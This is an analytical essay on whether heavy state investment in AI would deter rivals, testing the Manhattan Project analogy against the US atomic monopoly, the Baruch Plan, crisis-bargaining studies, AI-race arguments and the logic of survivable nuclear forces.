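# Do Past Strategic Technologies Show That Investing in AI Will Deter Rivals?

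## The argument from history and what it must show

Deterrence means persuading a rival not to act by making it expect that acting will fail or do it more harm than good. States have often sought deterrence through technology, and the atomic bomb is usually the first example given. Since 2024 American officials and advisers have compared the development of artificial intelligence (AI) with the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb. Many who make this comparison infer that a state that spends heavily enough on AI will be safer from its rivals. Other analysts prefer different precedents, including the precision-guided weapons of the late Cold War, the electrification of industry and the hacking tools of the past two decades. These comparisons lead to different advice, and each depends on a chain of historical claims that may be false.

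### The claim as officials make it

Congress set up the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 to study what trade with China means for American security. The commission's 2024 annual report to Congress made 32 recommendations (*2024 Executive Summary*, 2024). According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the top one was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the commission defined as systems at least as good as people across all cognitive domains. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, said at the time that, historically, countries that are first to exploit a period of rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power.

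Chris Wright, the US Energy Secretary, took up the comparison soon after he entered office. His department runs the laboratories that grew out of the Manhattan Project. In his address of 5 February, transcribed in the Department of Energy's *Secretary Chris Wright Delivers Welcome Remarks to DOE Staff* (2025), he credited nuclear weapons with winning the war, keeping the peace afterwards and winning the Cold War. The department's *Secretary Wright Emphasizes Importance of AI Leadership, Nuclear Modernization* (2025) reports that he visited the Los Alamos and Sandia laboratories later that month and spoke of AI as the "next race" in a great power competition. At Oak Ridge on 28 February he called for a "Manhattan Project 2", according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Energy Secretary focuses on American leadership during ORNL visit*. WPLN's *We're at the start of Manhattan Project 2* gives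 a fuller version of the remark, which is about winning. He said it was critical that the United States win this race as it had won the first. The Hill's *Trump Energy secretary* reports that he repeated the comparison on X.

More recent official statements address other subjects. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), President Trump signed an executive order on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The order uses the new term for AI in general, whereas researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Trump then formed a task force with 120 days to report on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties and standards for advanced models, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's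 *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published on 18 November, has a chapter on China's bid to control the whole chain of AI technology from chips to models. As summarized in UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026), the commission found a wide gap in computing power between the two countries and attributed it mainly to American export restrictions.

The newest statement dates from 3 December 2026, when administration officials met six companies that had signed a White House accord on AI. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists what the companies agreed to, including an external auditor of model safety by the end of the year and minimum internal controls by the end of January 2027. These commitments are meant to keep models under their makers' control, and export restrictions are meant to keep a rival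 from building something, so neither amounts to a claim that AI will deter rivals.

Wright claimed that the bomb kept the peace and that AI is the same kind of race. Neither is a claim that AI will also keep the peace, so the full argument has to be assembled from parts. Winning a race is also different from deterring a rival. The United States won the race to the bomb in 1945. Its bomb may have deterred other acts, but it did not deter the Soviet Union from testing its own four years later. A claim about deterrence therefore needs to specify which rival is deterred from doing what.

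### Kinds of threat, kinds of technology

In *Deterrence and Defense* (1961), the American political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished deterrence by punishment from deterrence by denial, a distinction most later writers use. Deterrence by punishment relies on a threat to harm the rival after it acts, as when a nuclear-armed state warns that it will destroy the cities of any state that destroys its own. Deterrence by denial relies on convincing the rival that its attack would fail. Mines and anti-ship missiles along a coast do this if the rival's admirals conclude that their landing force would not get ashore.

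Compellence is the use of threats to make a rival do or undo something, whereas deterrence uses threats to keep it from acting. The economist Thomas Schelling introduced the word in *Arms and Influence* (1966). A standard example is the American bombing of North Vietnam from 1965, which aimed to make Hanoi stop supporting the war in the South. Schelling thought compellence was harder than deterrence because a government that gives in to a compellent threat must visibly back down, while one that is deterred can say it never meant to act. Using a lead in AI to make a rival shut down an AI programme would be compellence, so proof that nuclear weapons had deterred attacks would not show that this could work.

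The technologies also differ in kind. Strategic investment is large, sustained spending that a state makes or steers on a technology for its power and security. The usual example is the Manhattan Project, which cost about $2 billion at the time. A general-purpose technology is one that people use across the whole economy, that keeps improving and that depends on many complementary changes. The steam engine, for example, was first used to pump out mines and later drove mills, trains and ships. The atomic bomb came from strategic investment but was never a general-purpose technology. AI is one, so a precedent that resembles AI in how it was funded may still be a poor guide to the technology itself.

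### Five conditions for a deterrent

Snyder treated deterrence as a calculation in the mind of the party that the deterrer hopes to stop. That party weighs the value of what it wants, the cost of each response it might meet, the probability of each response, and its chance of success if the response comes. A much simplified version fits on one line. Let V be the value of the prize, p the rival's estimate of its chance of winning it, C the harm that retaliation would do, and r the rival's estimate of the chance that retaliation comes. Attack looks worthwhile when

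pV − rC > 0.

Suppose V is 10, p is 0.8, C is 50 and r is 0.1. The result is 8 − 5 = 3, so the rival attacks. If the rival takes the threat more seriously and r rises to 0.2, the result falls to −2 and punishment deters. If instead the defender builds defences that cut p to 0.4, the result is 4 − 5 = −1, and denial deters with no change in the threat.

The zero on the right-hand side is correct only if the rival is safe as long as it holds still. Schelling pointed out that a threat to shoot someone who takes one more step deters only if it comes with an assurance that the person will live if they stop. Suppose r is 0.2 and the rival sees a 0.1 chance of being attacked, with a loss of 30, even if it holds still. Holding still is then worth −3 and attacking is worth −2, so the threat no longer deters the rival, even though the weapon is the same.

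Five conditions follow. Neither author drew them up as a list, but the reasoning behind them is in one or the other.

- Effect: the weapon can hurt the rival or deny it the prize. This fixes C and p.
- Visibility: the rival knows about the capability. All the probabilities above are the rival's own estimates, so a perfect secret deters nobody.
- Credibility: the rival believes that the owner would use the weapon, which is what r measures. Snyder thought denial had an advantage here, since a state under attack will defend its ground more readily than it will start an exchange that could destroy its own cities.
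- Survivability: an attack would not remove the weapon. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) Schelling worked through how two states with vulnerable forces can each come to fear the other's first strike, and strike first for that reason alone.
- Restraint: the owner leaves alone a rival that complies.

These conditions can conflict. A demonstration that convinces a rival of a weapon's effect may also help the rival build a defence. A force strong enough to win outright can make it harder to assure a rival that it will be safe if it holds back.

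### The premises, and what would refute them

In these terms the argument from history has four premises and a conclusion, and different evidence bears on each.

1. State investment produced the capability. A case fails here if the money went in and no working system came out, or if the system came mainly from somewhere else, such as private firms or stolen research. Budgets, dates and test records usually settle the matter.
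2. The capability deterred a rival. This is false if the rival acted anyway, if it never intended to act, or if something else held it back, such as exhaustion after a war. The owner's archives are of limited use, because its officials could only guess at what the rival would otherwise have done. The best evidence is in the rival's own papers.
3. It deterred because the five conditions held. Two sorts of case would count against this: rivals that held back although a condition was missing, and rivals that attacked although all five were in place. One case on its own cannot separate the conditions from everything else that was going on.
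4. AI meets the same conditions. No amount of history can establish this, since it is a claim about a present technology. Evidence that AI lacks even one of the five would refute it. An article from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, argues that visibility is doubtful: neither side is likely to have intelligence good enough to tell when the other has reached superintelligence.
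5. Therefore investment in AI will deter. The conclusion can fail even when all four premises are true. The conditions describe a finished capability, and a rival might attack the programme before it is finished, or match the spending so that neither side ends up safer.

If Wright's account of the Cold War is right, it supports the claim that the bomb deterred. It does not support the claim that AI meets the conditions, which seems at least as doubtful. The doubts also compound. If each of the four premises has an 80 per cent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is about 41 per cent. These figures are only illustrative. If the argument fails, AI might still deter rivals, but the case for that would have to rest on evidence about AI.

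### Shared causes and surface likeness

The argument by analogy is that the bomb had certain features and deterred rivals, AI has the same features, and so AI will deter rivals too. Its strength depends on whether the shared features caused the deterrence, because two technologies can share many features that had no part in it.

*AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) includes a table of ten traits that nuclear weapons share with AI and ten that only AI has. The shared traits include dual use, military applications, rapid development and an edge for great powers. None of these explains why the bomb would have deterred anyone, and military aircraft have most of them too. The table also lists the capacity to cause mutual assured destruction as a shared trait, which would bear directly on deterrence if AI had it. But the analogy was supposed to help decide whether AI has that capacity,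 so the argument cannot assume it.

The differences are more informative, because several of them affect a condition for deterrence. Klyman and Piliero note that AI's advantages do not plateau. Nuclear weapons have a rough ceiling, since a state that can already destroy a rival's cities after absorbing an attack gains little from more warheads. Without such a ceiling, neither side may ever judge that it has enough. They also note that AI has not yet caused mass deaths, so no government has seen an equivalent of Hiroshima, which weakens both visibility and credibility. Decentralised development leaves an attacker no single site to destroy, but it also makes a lead harder to keep. Klyman and Piliero compiled the table with arms control in mind and concluded that the differences outweigh the similarities, but for deterrence the number of entries on each side matters less than which ones affect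 a condition.

A comparison can be sound on one point and misleading on another. An essay that War on the Rocks published in September 2026 compares the American president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons to AI company heads' power to release a model. The parallel holds as a warning about concentrated power, but it does not help in judging whether a deterrent threat is credible. The president can threaten a rival state with retaliation, whereas the harm from a released model comes later, through whoever chooses to misuse it.

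Leaders seldom sort features in this way. *Analogies at War* (1992), by the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong, examines how American leaders reasoned in 1965 when they decided to bomb North Vietnam and then to fight a large ground war in the South. They invoked Munich, where Britain and France gave way to Hitler in 1938, Dien Bien Phu, where Vietnamese forces defeated the French in 1954, and above all Korea. Khong found that they used these precedents to decide what kind of problem they faced, how much was at stake, which remedies would work, whether those remedies were right and what the dangers were. Korea seemed to answer all these questions. A communist North was attacking a southern ally, American troops had saved such an ally before, and the danger was provoking China, which had entered the Korean War as those troops neared its border. Khong argues that this is why President Johnson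 chose gradual escalation over both withdrawal and a much heavier assault.

George Ball, the under secretary of state, objected at the time that the two wars differed in crucial ways. South Korea had a stable government, soldiers willing to fight and a United Nations mandate behind its defence, and its war had begun with an open invasion. South Vietnam had a succession of weak governments and faced an insurgency. Ball was in effect arguing that the causes of the earlier success were absent in Vietnam. Khong used findings from cognitive psychology to explain why Ball's colleagues kept the analogy anyway. People choose precedents that are easy to remember and look similar on the surface, then interpret new information to fit them.

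Sceptics of this view argue that leaders cite history to win support for decisions they made for other reasons. Khong answered with records of private deliberations, in which officials relied on the same precedents even though they had no public to persuade. Wright's comparisons come from speeches and a social media post, so they don't show whether the Manhattan Project comparison guides American AI policy or is mainly used to promote it.

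### What a loose analogy can still do

Scholars have found uses for the nuclear comparison that don't require AI to closely resemble nuclear technology. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on the nuclear domain for lessons about AI. She searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web with terms such as "arms control" and "nonproliferation", then followed up reference lists. She included works that focused mainly on AI risk or governance and explicitly used nuclear history or theory. She excluded works that discussed the analogy without engaging a nuclear case or theory, and works that made no recommendations. These rules favour authors who thought the comparison worth pursuing, so the sample is useful for studying how people use the analogy but is poor evidence of how often it holds.

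Hatz sorted the works into four problem areas: the early development and governance of a transformative technology, international security and strategy, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. Deterrence is a small part of the second. She describes two proposals that rely on deterrent threats. Under MAIM (Mutual Assured AI Malfunction), states would threaten to sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance. The other proposal is to threaten retaliation for attacks on essential AI infrastructure. Much of the remaining literature is about how to govern AI, and its arguments for borrowing an inspection scheme or a safety rule do not support a claim about deterrence.

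Her central finding is that a comparison can be useful where the cases differ. It can give analysts terms, such as mutual vulnerability, for saying exactly how AI departs from the nuclear case. It can also provide warnings. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, and one work in the review attributes this to a Soviet belief that the plan would cement American dominance. AI proposals that lock in one country's lead may also be rejected. Finally, a comparison can make ambitious proposals easier to take seriously, because governments once seriously discussed giving up national control of the bomb.

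This is a good defence of studying the nuclear case, but it does not justify the argument for investment. Hatz says explicitly that these uses need some common ground, but much less similarity than a direct transfer of policy would. Inferring that AI will deter rivals because the bomb did is a direct transfer, so the causes of deterrence have to match in the two cases.

She also notes two limits on any lesson from the bomb. History offers no direct counterfactuals, a point she takes from the philosopher Toby Ord, and there is only one case, as Zaidi and Dafoe warn in their study of the Baruch Plan. The lack of a counterfactual is a particular problem for deterrence, because success means that something did not happen. Archives can sometimes reveal what a rival planned and why it held back, but nobody can observe a Cold War without nuclear weapons to see whether the peace would have lasted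 anyway. Other technologies add cases, though each resembles AI in different respects.

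## The atomic monopoly and the case for getting to advanced AI first

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from its first test in July 1945 until the Soviet test of August 1949. This is the closest precedent for what advocates of a national AI effort want, a period in which one side has a decisive technology and its rivals do not. They expect such a lead to deter attacks and to make rivals accept the leader's terms. The record of those years offers some evidence that the monopoly deterred attacks, but very little that it won concessions.

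### What a lead in AI is supposed to do

The most detailed version of the view comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who published a series of essays called "Situational Awareness" in June 2024. In one of them, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argues that superintelligence would mean billions of automated scientists and engineers, and that a state that set them to work on weapons could make decades of military progress in a few years. He compares this to the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years beat the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, even against a nuclear-armed rival, because better sensors could find the rival's submarines and swarms of tiny drones could sabotage its missiles.

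Most of Aschenbrenner's argument is for dominance, and deterrence comes in only near the end. He wants a lead of about two years, partly as a safety margin, since a country two months ahead could not stop for six months to check that its systems were under control without losing its lead. The lead would also give the United States bargaining power. Once it was clear that the United States would win, it would offer not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of AI in return for non-proliferation and safety rules. He hopes the offer would also head off a last attempt at sabotage. His plan therefore depends on compelling China to accept the rules as well as deterring it from sabotage.

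Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed something similar in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He suggested that a coalition of democracies seek "a clear advantage (even just a temporary one)" in powerful AI, as quoted in *The Hopium Wars*, a critique by the physicist Max Tegmark. The coalition would combine military superiority with an offer to share AI's benefits, until its adversaries preferred accepting the offer to competing further. Tegmark objects that only the machines would win such a race. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei expects that a coalition with predominance in AI could defend itself against autocracies and contain them.

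Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes a scenario in which American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones in 2028, and calls that lead "a powerful deterrent to aggression". It does not specify the aggression, though the surrounding passage is about Chinese hackers in American networks. The paper puts the actual American lead in May 2026 at several months or more. It proposes widening the lead mainly by tightening controls on chip exports and stopping Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones. Slowing a rival is different from a concentrated national effort, and Anthropic competes with the companies these measures would slow. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in ChinAI, a newsletter on Chinese AI, criticises the paper for asserting its beliefs with unfounded confidence.

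Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* reports 24 signatories to Pax Silica, a coalition of sorts led by the United States to secure the AI supply chain from minerals to models. The European Union joined in late June 2026, after initial opposition from France. The initiative may make its members' supplies safer. A secure supply of chips can help them build a lead in AI, but it does not deter rivals by itself.

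The nearest thing to an official Manhattan Project for AI is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), describes a race for "global technology dominance" and calls for an effort comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project, which it credits with helping to win the Second World War. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025) gives the aim as doubling the productivity and impact of American science. That is a reasonable goal for a research programme, but neither document identifies which state the mission is meant to deter, or from what act.

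All these plans assume that effort will produce a lead, but whether it does depends on timing. Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, point out that the United States could have spent 40 per cent of its GDP on military nuclear physics in 1932 and probably still have had no bomb by 1935, because nobody yet knew which engineering problems to fund. By 1942 physicists did know, and more money could save years. Levin and Maas call this stage a "runway". In 2020 they thought that research on artificial general intelligence had probably not reached it, whereas Aschenbrenner's argument requires that it has, or soon will.

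### How much of a weapon the monopoly was

The Manhattan Project passes the first test of the argument from history, since state investment produced a working weapon. The project built very few weapons at first. The figures below come from records the US government later declassified. The 1945 figure is for the end of the year, and the others are for midyear.

| Year | American atomic bombs | Soviet actions |
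|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | Stalin gives the bomb project top priority in August |
| 1946 | 9 | Soviet troops leave Iran; Moscow opposes the Baruch Plan |
| 1947 | 13 | Polish communists take full control through a rigged election |
| 1948 | 50 | Czechoslovak communists seize power; the Berlin blockade begins |
| 1949 | 170 | The blockade ends in May; the Soviet Union tests a bomb in August |

Even these numbers overstate what the United States could have used. In *The Origins of Overkill* (1983), the historian David Alan Rosenberg reports that every bomb in the stockpile up to mid-1948 was stored unassembled, and that a team of 39 men needed more than two days to put one together. Only about 30 bombers, all in a single group in New Mexico, could carry one. President Truman was shocked when David Lilienthal, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, described the stockpile to him in April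 1947.

Trained crews were scarce too. In January 1949 General Curtis LeMay, who had just taken over Strategic Air Command, ordered his bombers to stage a mock attack on Dayton, Ohio. By his account, not one aircraft finished the mission as planned.

A few months later a committee of officers under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon assessed a plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It expected the attack to kill 2.7 million people and destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industrial capacity. But it concluded that this would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or stop the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe. In Snyder's calculation, C was therefore large but p barely changed, because the bomb could do terrible harm without keeping Stalin from taking Western Europe, which was what American planners feared most.

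Deterrence depended on Stalin's own estimate of the American arsenal, and he had some information to base it on. In 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who spied for the Soviet Union at Los Alamos, passed on production figures for plutonium and enriched uranium, from which Soviet scientists could work out roughly how many bombs to expect.

### What it prevented and what it did not

The monopoly did not keep the Soviet Union out of Eastern Europe. Soviet troops were already there when the war ended, and between 1945 and 1948 Moscow installed communist governments across most of the region. James Byrnes, the American secretary of state, had hoped that the bomb would make Soviet diplomats easier to deal with. At the London conference of foreign ministers in September 1945, the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, joked about whether Byrnes had an atomic bomb in his pocket and conceded nothing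 important. A year later Stalin told the journalist Alexander Werth that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves, though he had good reason to say this whether or not he believed it.

Iran looks more like a success. Soviet troops stayed in the north of the country past the agreed deadline of March 1946 but left that May. Truman later claimed to have sent Stalin an ultimatum, but historians have found no record of one. Iran had also promised Stalin an oil concession in return for leaving.

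The Berlin blockade is the hardest case to reconcile with the belief that the American atomic monopoly deterred the Soviet Union. In June 1948, while the United States was still the only nuclear-armed country, the Soviet Union cut the road, rail and canal routes to the western sectors of the city. It was trying to make the Western powers abandon either Berlin or their plans for a West German state. In July Truman sent 60 B-29 bombers to Britain, and newspapers called them atomic bombers. But none had the modifications needed to carry an atomic bomb, and the bombs stayed in the United States. The blockade went on for another ten months, until an airlift had shown that the city could survive without the land and water routes.

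If the bombers were supposed to make Stalin lift the blockade, they failed, or at least worked so slowly that the airlift better explains why he lifted it. They may still have deterred Soviet attacks on the airlift. Soviet forces harassed the transport aircraft but never set out to shoot them down, though that would have been the quickest way to win. Fear of the bomb could explain that restraint, but so could fear of any war with the United States, and the two are hard to separate.

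The last and largest claim is that the monopoly kept the Soviet army out of Western Europe. No attack came, but the monopoly prevented one only if Stalin would otherwise have ordered it. John Lewis Gaddis argues in *The Cold War* (2005) that Stalin wanted to dominate Europe as completely as Hitler had, but expected to do so through quarrels among the capitalist powers rather than a war of conquest. Geoffrey Roberts argues in *Stalin's Wars* (2006) that Stalin wanted to preserve the wartime alliance and keep a belt of friendly states on his border.

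Historians can disagree this widely because the evidence fits both accounts. Russia has opened only part of the archives, and Stalin seldom wrote down his reasons. A 1946 Soviet plan for the occupation forces in Germany was defensive, but it would have reflected what Soviet leaders told the army to expect, and Stalin could have changed his mind. The Soviet Union had lost some 27 million people in the war and had cut its armed forces from over 11 million to under 3 million by 1948, which would have discouraged an invasion even without the American bomb. Gaddis also thinks Stalin hoped to win without a war, so it is unclear how much there was for the bomb to deter.

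David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) seems to give the most defensible answer. It concludes that the American atomic monopoly probably made Stalin more careful about using force but also less willing to compromise, for fear of looking weak. Advocates of an AI lead count on that caution, but the deals they propose also require a rival to make concessions while it is behind.

### Threats and crises in larger samples

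Four years of dealings with one dictator provide little evidence. In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), the political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann looked for a broader pattern in 210 compellent threats made between 1918 and 2001. They counted a threat as successful if the target gave in without a major fight. Threats by nuclear-armed states succeeded about 20 per cent of the time, compared with about 32 per cent for threats by other states.

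The two groups of states made different demands of different targets, so the gap does not show that nuclear weapons make threats less effective. After adjusting for such differences, Sechser and Fuhrmann found no reliable advantage for nuclear-armed states. They argue that a compellent threat works best when the challenger could take what it wants by force, or could carry out the threat with little harm to itself. Nuclear weapons are no good for seizing territory, and using them over an ordinary dispute would do the user great harm. Targets may give way to a nuclear power before it makes any explicit threat, which would keep the easy successes out of the data. Sechser and Fuhrmann tested for this and got the same result, though silent concessions are hard to find.

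Matthew Kroenig reached the opposite conclusion in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, published in the same year and journal. He examined 20 crises in which both sides had nuclear weapons. The side with more warheads got what it wanted a little over half the time, compared with about one time in six for the side with fewer. Kroenig thinks that a crisis between nuclear powers is a contest of risk-taking, and that the state with the bigger arsenal can take more risks because it would suffer somewhat less in a nuclear war.

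The studies differ partly because they count different things. Kroenig counts a state that successfully resists a demand as having won the crisis, even though it has not compelled anyone, so his figures mix deterrence with compellence. The samples also barely overlap. Sechser and Fuhrmann included threats against states with no nuclear weapons, which Kroenig left out. Kroenig's evidence is also thin, because his twenty crises yield only 52 observations, even with each side of each confrontation counted separately, and observations from the same crisis are not independent.

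Kroenig's rule excludes the entire American monopoly, because the Soviet Union had no bomb. Sechser and Fuhrmann's study is therefore more relevant to the years 1945 to 1949, and it gives little support to the hope of compelling rivals. It is less clear which study applies to AI. China has nuclear weapons and a strong AI industry, so a modest American lead would look more like one of Kroenig's lopsided crises. But Kroenig measured warheads, and a lead in AI would matter in his account only if it changed how badly each side would fare in a war.

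### The Baruch Plan

The United States tried to trade its monopoly for a lasting settlement. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier and Truman's delegate to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or control all dangerous atomic work, beginning with uranium mines. Inspectors would look for violations, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto punishment for them. Once the controls were working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had.

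Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the steps in reverse. States would first ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks within three months. Controls would come later, and the veto would remain. The commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further.

Each side wanted the other to take the first risk. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its own programme while the Americans still had bombs, and afterwards only the Americans would have known from experience how to build more. Gromyko's plan would have required the Americans to disarm before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing. Better terms might not have led to an agreement, since Stalin had started a crash programme within weeks of Hiroshima and may never have meant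 to give it up.

The deal Aschenbrenner wants to offer China resembles Baruch's. He argues that the United States offered other countries help with peaceful uses of nuclear technology in exchange for non-proliferation, and that no other approach has worked. But the deal that worked was the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which the Soviet Union helped draft when it already had thousands of warheads. Most of the states that agreed to forgo nuclear weapons under the treaty had never had them. When the United States still had a nuclear monopoly, it offered Baruch's deal to its one important rival, the Soviet Union, which rejected it.

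### The Manhattan Trap and the best reply to it

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the assumptions behind the race to superintelligence but argue that racing is still a mistake. The first assumption is that superintelligence would give whoever builds it first a decisive military advantage. This requires progress to come in a sudden leap, since rivals could keep up with gradual gains, and the resulting system to be strong enough to defeat a nuclear deterrent. The second is that states understand all this and care above all about survival, since otherwise there would be no rivals to race against.

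If both are true, three dangers follow. A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has a reason to attack first, perhaps with a limited strike on data centres or chip factories that it hopes will not lead to all-out war. An advance large enough to overwhelm every other military would also leave very little time to learn how to control the system. And whoever controlled it, whether a company or a government office, would have the same crushing advantage over fellow citizens as over foreign armies, which could threaten the democracy it was meant to defend.

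Katzke and Futerman think a racing state could avoid the first danger in only three ways. Its rivals might not realise what superintelligence means, but then the race has no point. It might keep the project secret, which seems unlikely given the size of the data centres. Or its rivals might believe they could still win, but then the race is close and leaves no margin for safety. Successful espionage would let rivals keep pace, while preventing it would give them more reason to attack. Espionage did help a rival catch up after the Manhattan Project. With help from Fuchs and other spies, the Soviet Union tested a near copy of the Nagasaki bomb in 1949. The United States had considered attacking before then but decided against it.

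Amodei's own reasoning illustrates the trap. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he doubts that nuclear deterrence would hold against powerful AI, which might find submarines or hack early-warning satellites, and he takes this as a reason to keep such AI out of autocrats' hands. Beijing could just as reasonably cite the same risk as a reason to keep such AI out of American hands.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each would prefer to hold back as long as the other does. In their illustration, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one side builds, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (These last two numbers follow their text; their printed table reverses them.) Let q be a state's estimate of the chance that its rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 10q, while building is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. Restraint is better whenever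 q is above one ninth, or about 11 per cent, so inspections could be far from perfect. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

The best reply is to dispute the 2, which is the value assigned to building superintelligence alone after subtracting the risks of war, lost control and tyranny. Nobody knows what that value should be. If it were 9, a state would need to be more than 50 per cent confident that its rival would hold back before restraint became the better choice. Above 10, building is better whatever the rival does, and the trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Levin and Maas expect this to happen once states can see a clear engineering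 path to AGI, because the advantage would be decisive and within reach.

Aschenbrenner adds that cheating would be more tempting under an AI agreement than it was under nuclear arms control. In the 1980s the superpowers could agree to cut their arsenals because each kept thousands of warheads, so secretly building a few hundred more would have gained little. If a few months' lead in AI is decisive, a country could gain that lead by cheating, and each side knows that the other is tempted. Katzke and Futerman answer that satellites can see the enormous data centres a superintelligence project would need. They concede that this could change if developers learned to spread training across many sites or needed much less computing power.

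This reply seriously weakens the claim that cooperation is the natural outcome. Katzke and Futerman show that racing is dangerous, but in their own numerical example, a state builds superintelligence despite a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it, because it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build it otherwise. States can also misjudge their rivals badly. As War on the Rocks recounts, the 1939 letter to Roosevelt that Albert Einstein signed warned that Germany might be building an atomic bomb, yet by 1942 Germany had given up on building one quickly.

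But the reply supports the case for racing only if the leader can get far enough ahead to be careful, and if its rivals let it. Aschenbrenner admits that the incentives to strike first would be "tremendous", at least initially. His plan therefore depends on China not attacking during the months when an attack would make most sense, and instead trusting an American promise of restraint that China would be less able to enforce as the American lead grew.

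## Mutual vulnerability, from nuclear forces to threats against AI projects

By the late 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union could each absorb a nuclear attack and still destroy the other. Neither could expect to win a nuclear war, so a lead in warheads mattered much less than it had when only the United States had them. Some analysts think this period is a better precedent for AI than the American monopoly. They think rivals are safer when each can always hurt the other, and that a state should spend its money on keeping that ability. The best-known version of this idea for AI is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states threaten to sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance. MAIM takes its name and much of its vocabulary from nuclear strategy, but it threatens to disrupt a rival's project rather than to retaliate after an attack.

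### Building a force that survives attack

Albert Wohlstetter disputed the common 1950s assumption that two countries with hydrogen bombs would deter each other automatically. He was an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that then worked mainly for the US Air Force, and he had led a study of American bomber bases. The study found that a surprise Soviet attack could destroy many of the bombers on the ground, especially at overseas bases.

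In *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1959), Wohlstetter turned this finding into a general argument. A rival deciding whether to attack cares about the weapons that would still work afterwards. Those weapons have to survive the attack, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past its defences and destroy their targets. The country that owns them must also be able to afford to keep them ready year after year. Even with thousands of bombs, it could fail at any of these points.

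Over the next decade the United States built much of what this argument called for, although rivalry between the armed services and exaggerated fears of a Soviet lead in missiles also drove the spending. The first Polaris submarine went on patrol in November 1960 with 16 nuclear missiles it could fire while submerged. By 1967 the Navy had 41 missile submarines. The Air Force put its first Minuteman missiles on alert in October 1962 and had 1,000 of them by 1967. Each sat in an underground concrete silo miles from the next, so one warhead could not destroy two. Radars in Greenland, Alaska and northern England would give about 15 minutes' warning of missiles coming over the Arctic, long enough to get some bombers into the air.

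All this cost far more than the bombs did. *Atomic Audit* (1998), a study edited by Stephen Schwartz, estimates that the United States spent about $5.5 trillion on nuclear weapons between 1940 and 1996, in 1996 prices. Only about 7 per cent went on developing and building the bombs and warheads. Most of the rest paid for delivering, controlling and defending against them. The Manhattan Project is therefore a poor guide to what a lasting deterrent costs, even for nuclear weapons.

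### A first strike on 200 missiles

A small example shows why survival matters so much. Suppose a defender has 200 missiles and an attacker aims one warhead at each. If the missiles stand in the open and each warhead has a 95 per cent chance of destroying its target, 10 missiles survive. If hardened silos cut that chance to 50 per cent, 100 survive. Suppose also that the other obstacles on Wohlstetter's list stop half the survivors from hitting anything, and that each hit does one unit of harm.

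The attacker's choice then follows from Snyder's calculation, pV − rC. As before, V is 10 and p is 0.8, so the expected gain, pV, is 8. The attacker estimates the chance of retaliation, r, at 0.2.

| Defender's force | Warheads aimed at each land-based missile | Missiles left | Harm from retaliation (C) | Value of attacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 missiles in the open | 1 | 10 | 5 | 8 − 1 = 7 |
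| 200 missiles in silos | 1 | 100 | 50 | 8 − 10 = −2 |
| 200 missiles in silos | 2 | 50 | 25 | 8 − 5 = 3 |
| 200 in silos, plus 48 on three hidden submarines | 2 | 98 | 49 | 8 − 9.8 = −1.8 |

With the missiles in the open, the attacker still gains from striking even if retaliation is certain, because a gain of 8 minus a loss of 5 leaves 3. Making the threat of retaliation more credible therefore can't deter the attack. Putting the missiles in silos makes the same threat sufficient, until the attacker builds enough warheads to send two at each silo. Submarines restore deterrence because the attacker doesn't know where to aim. These numbers are invented, but in real arms races, too, each side's spending can undo the other's. More accurate missiles later made silos easier to destroy, for example, which revived interest in counterforce.

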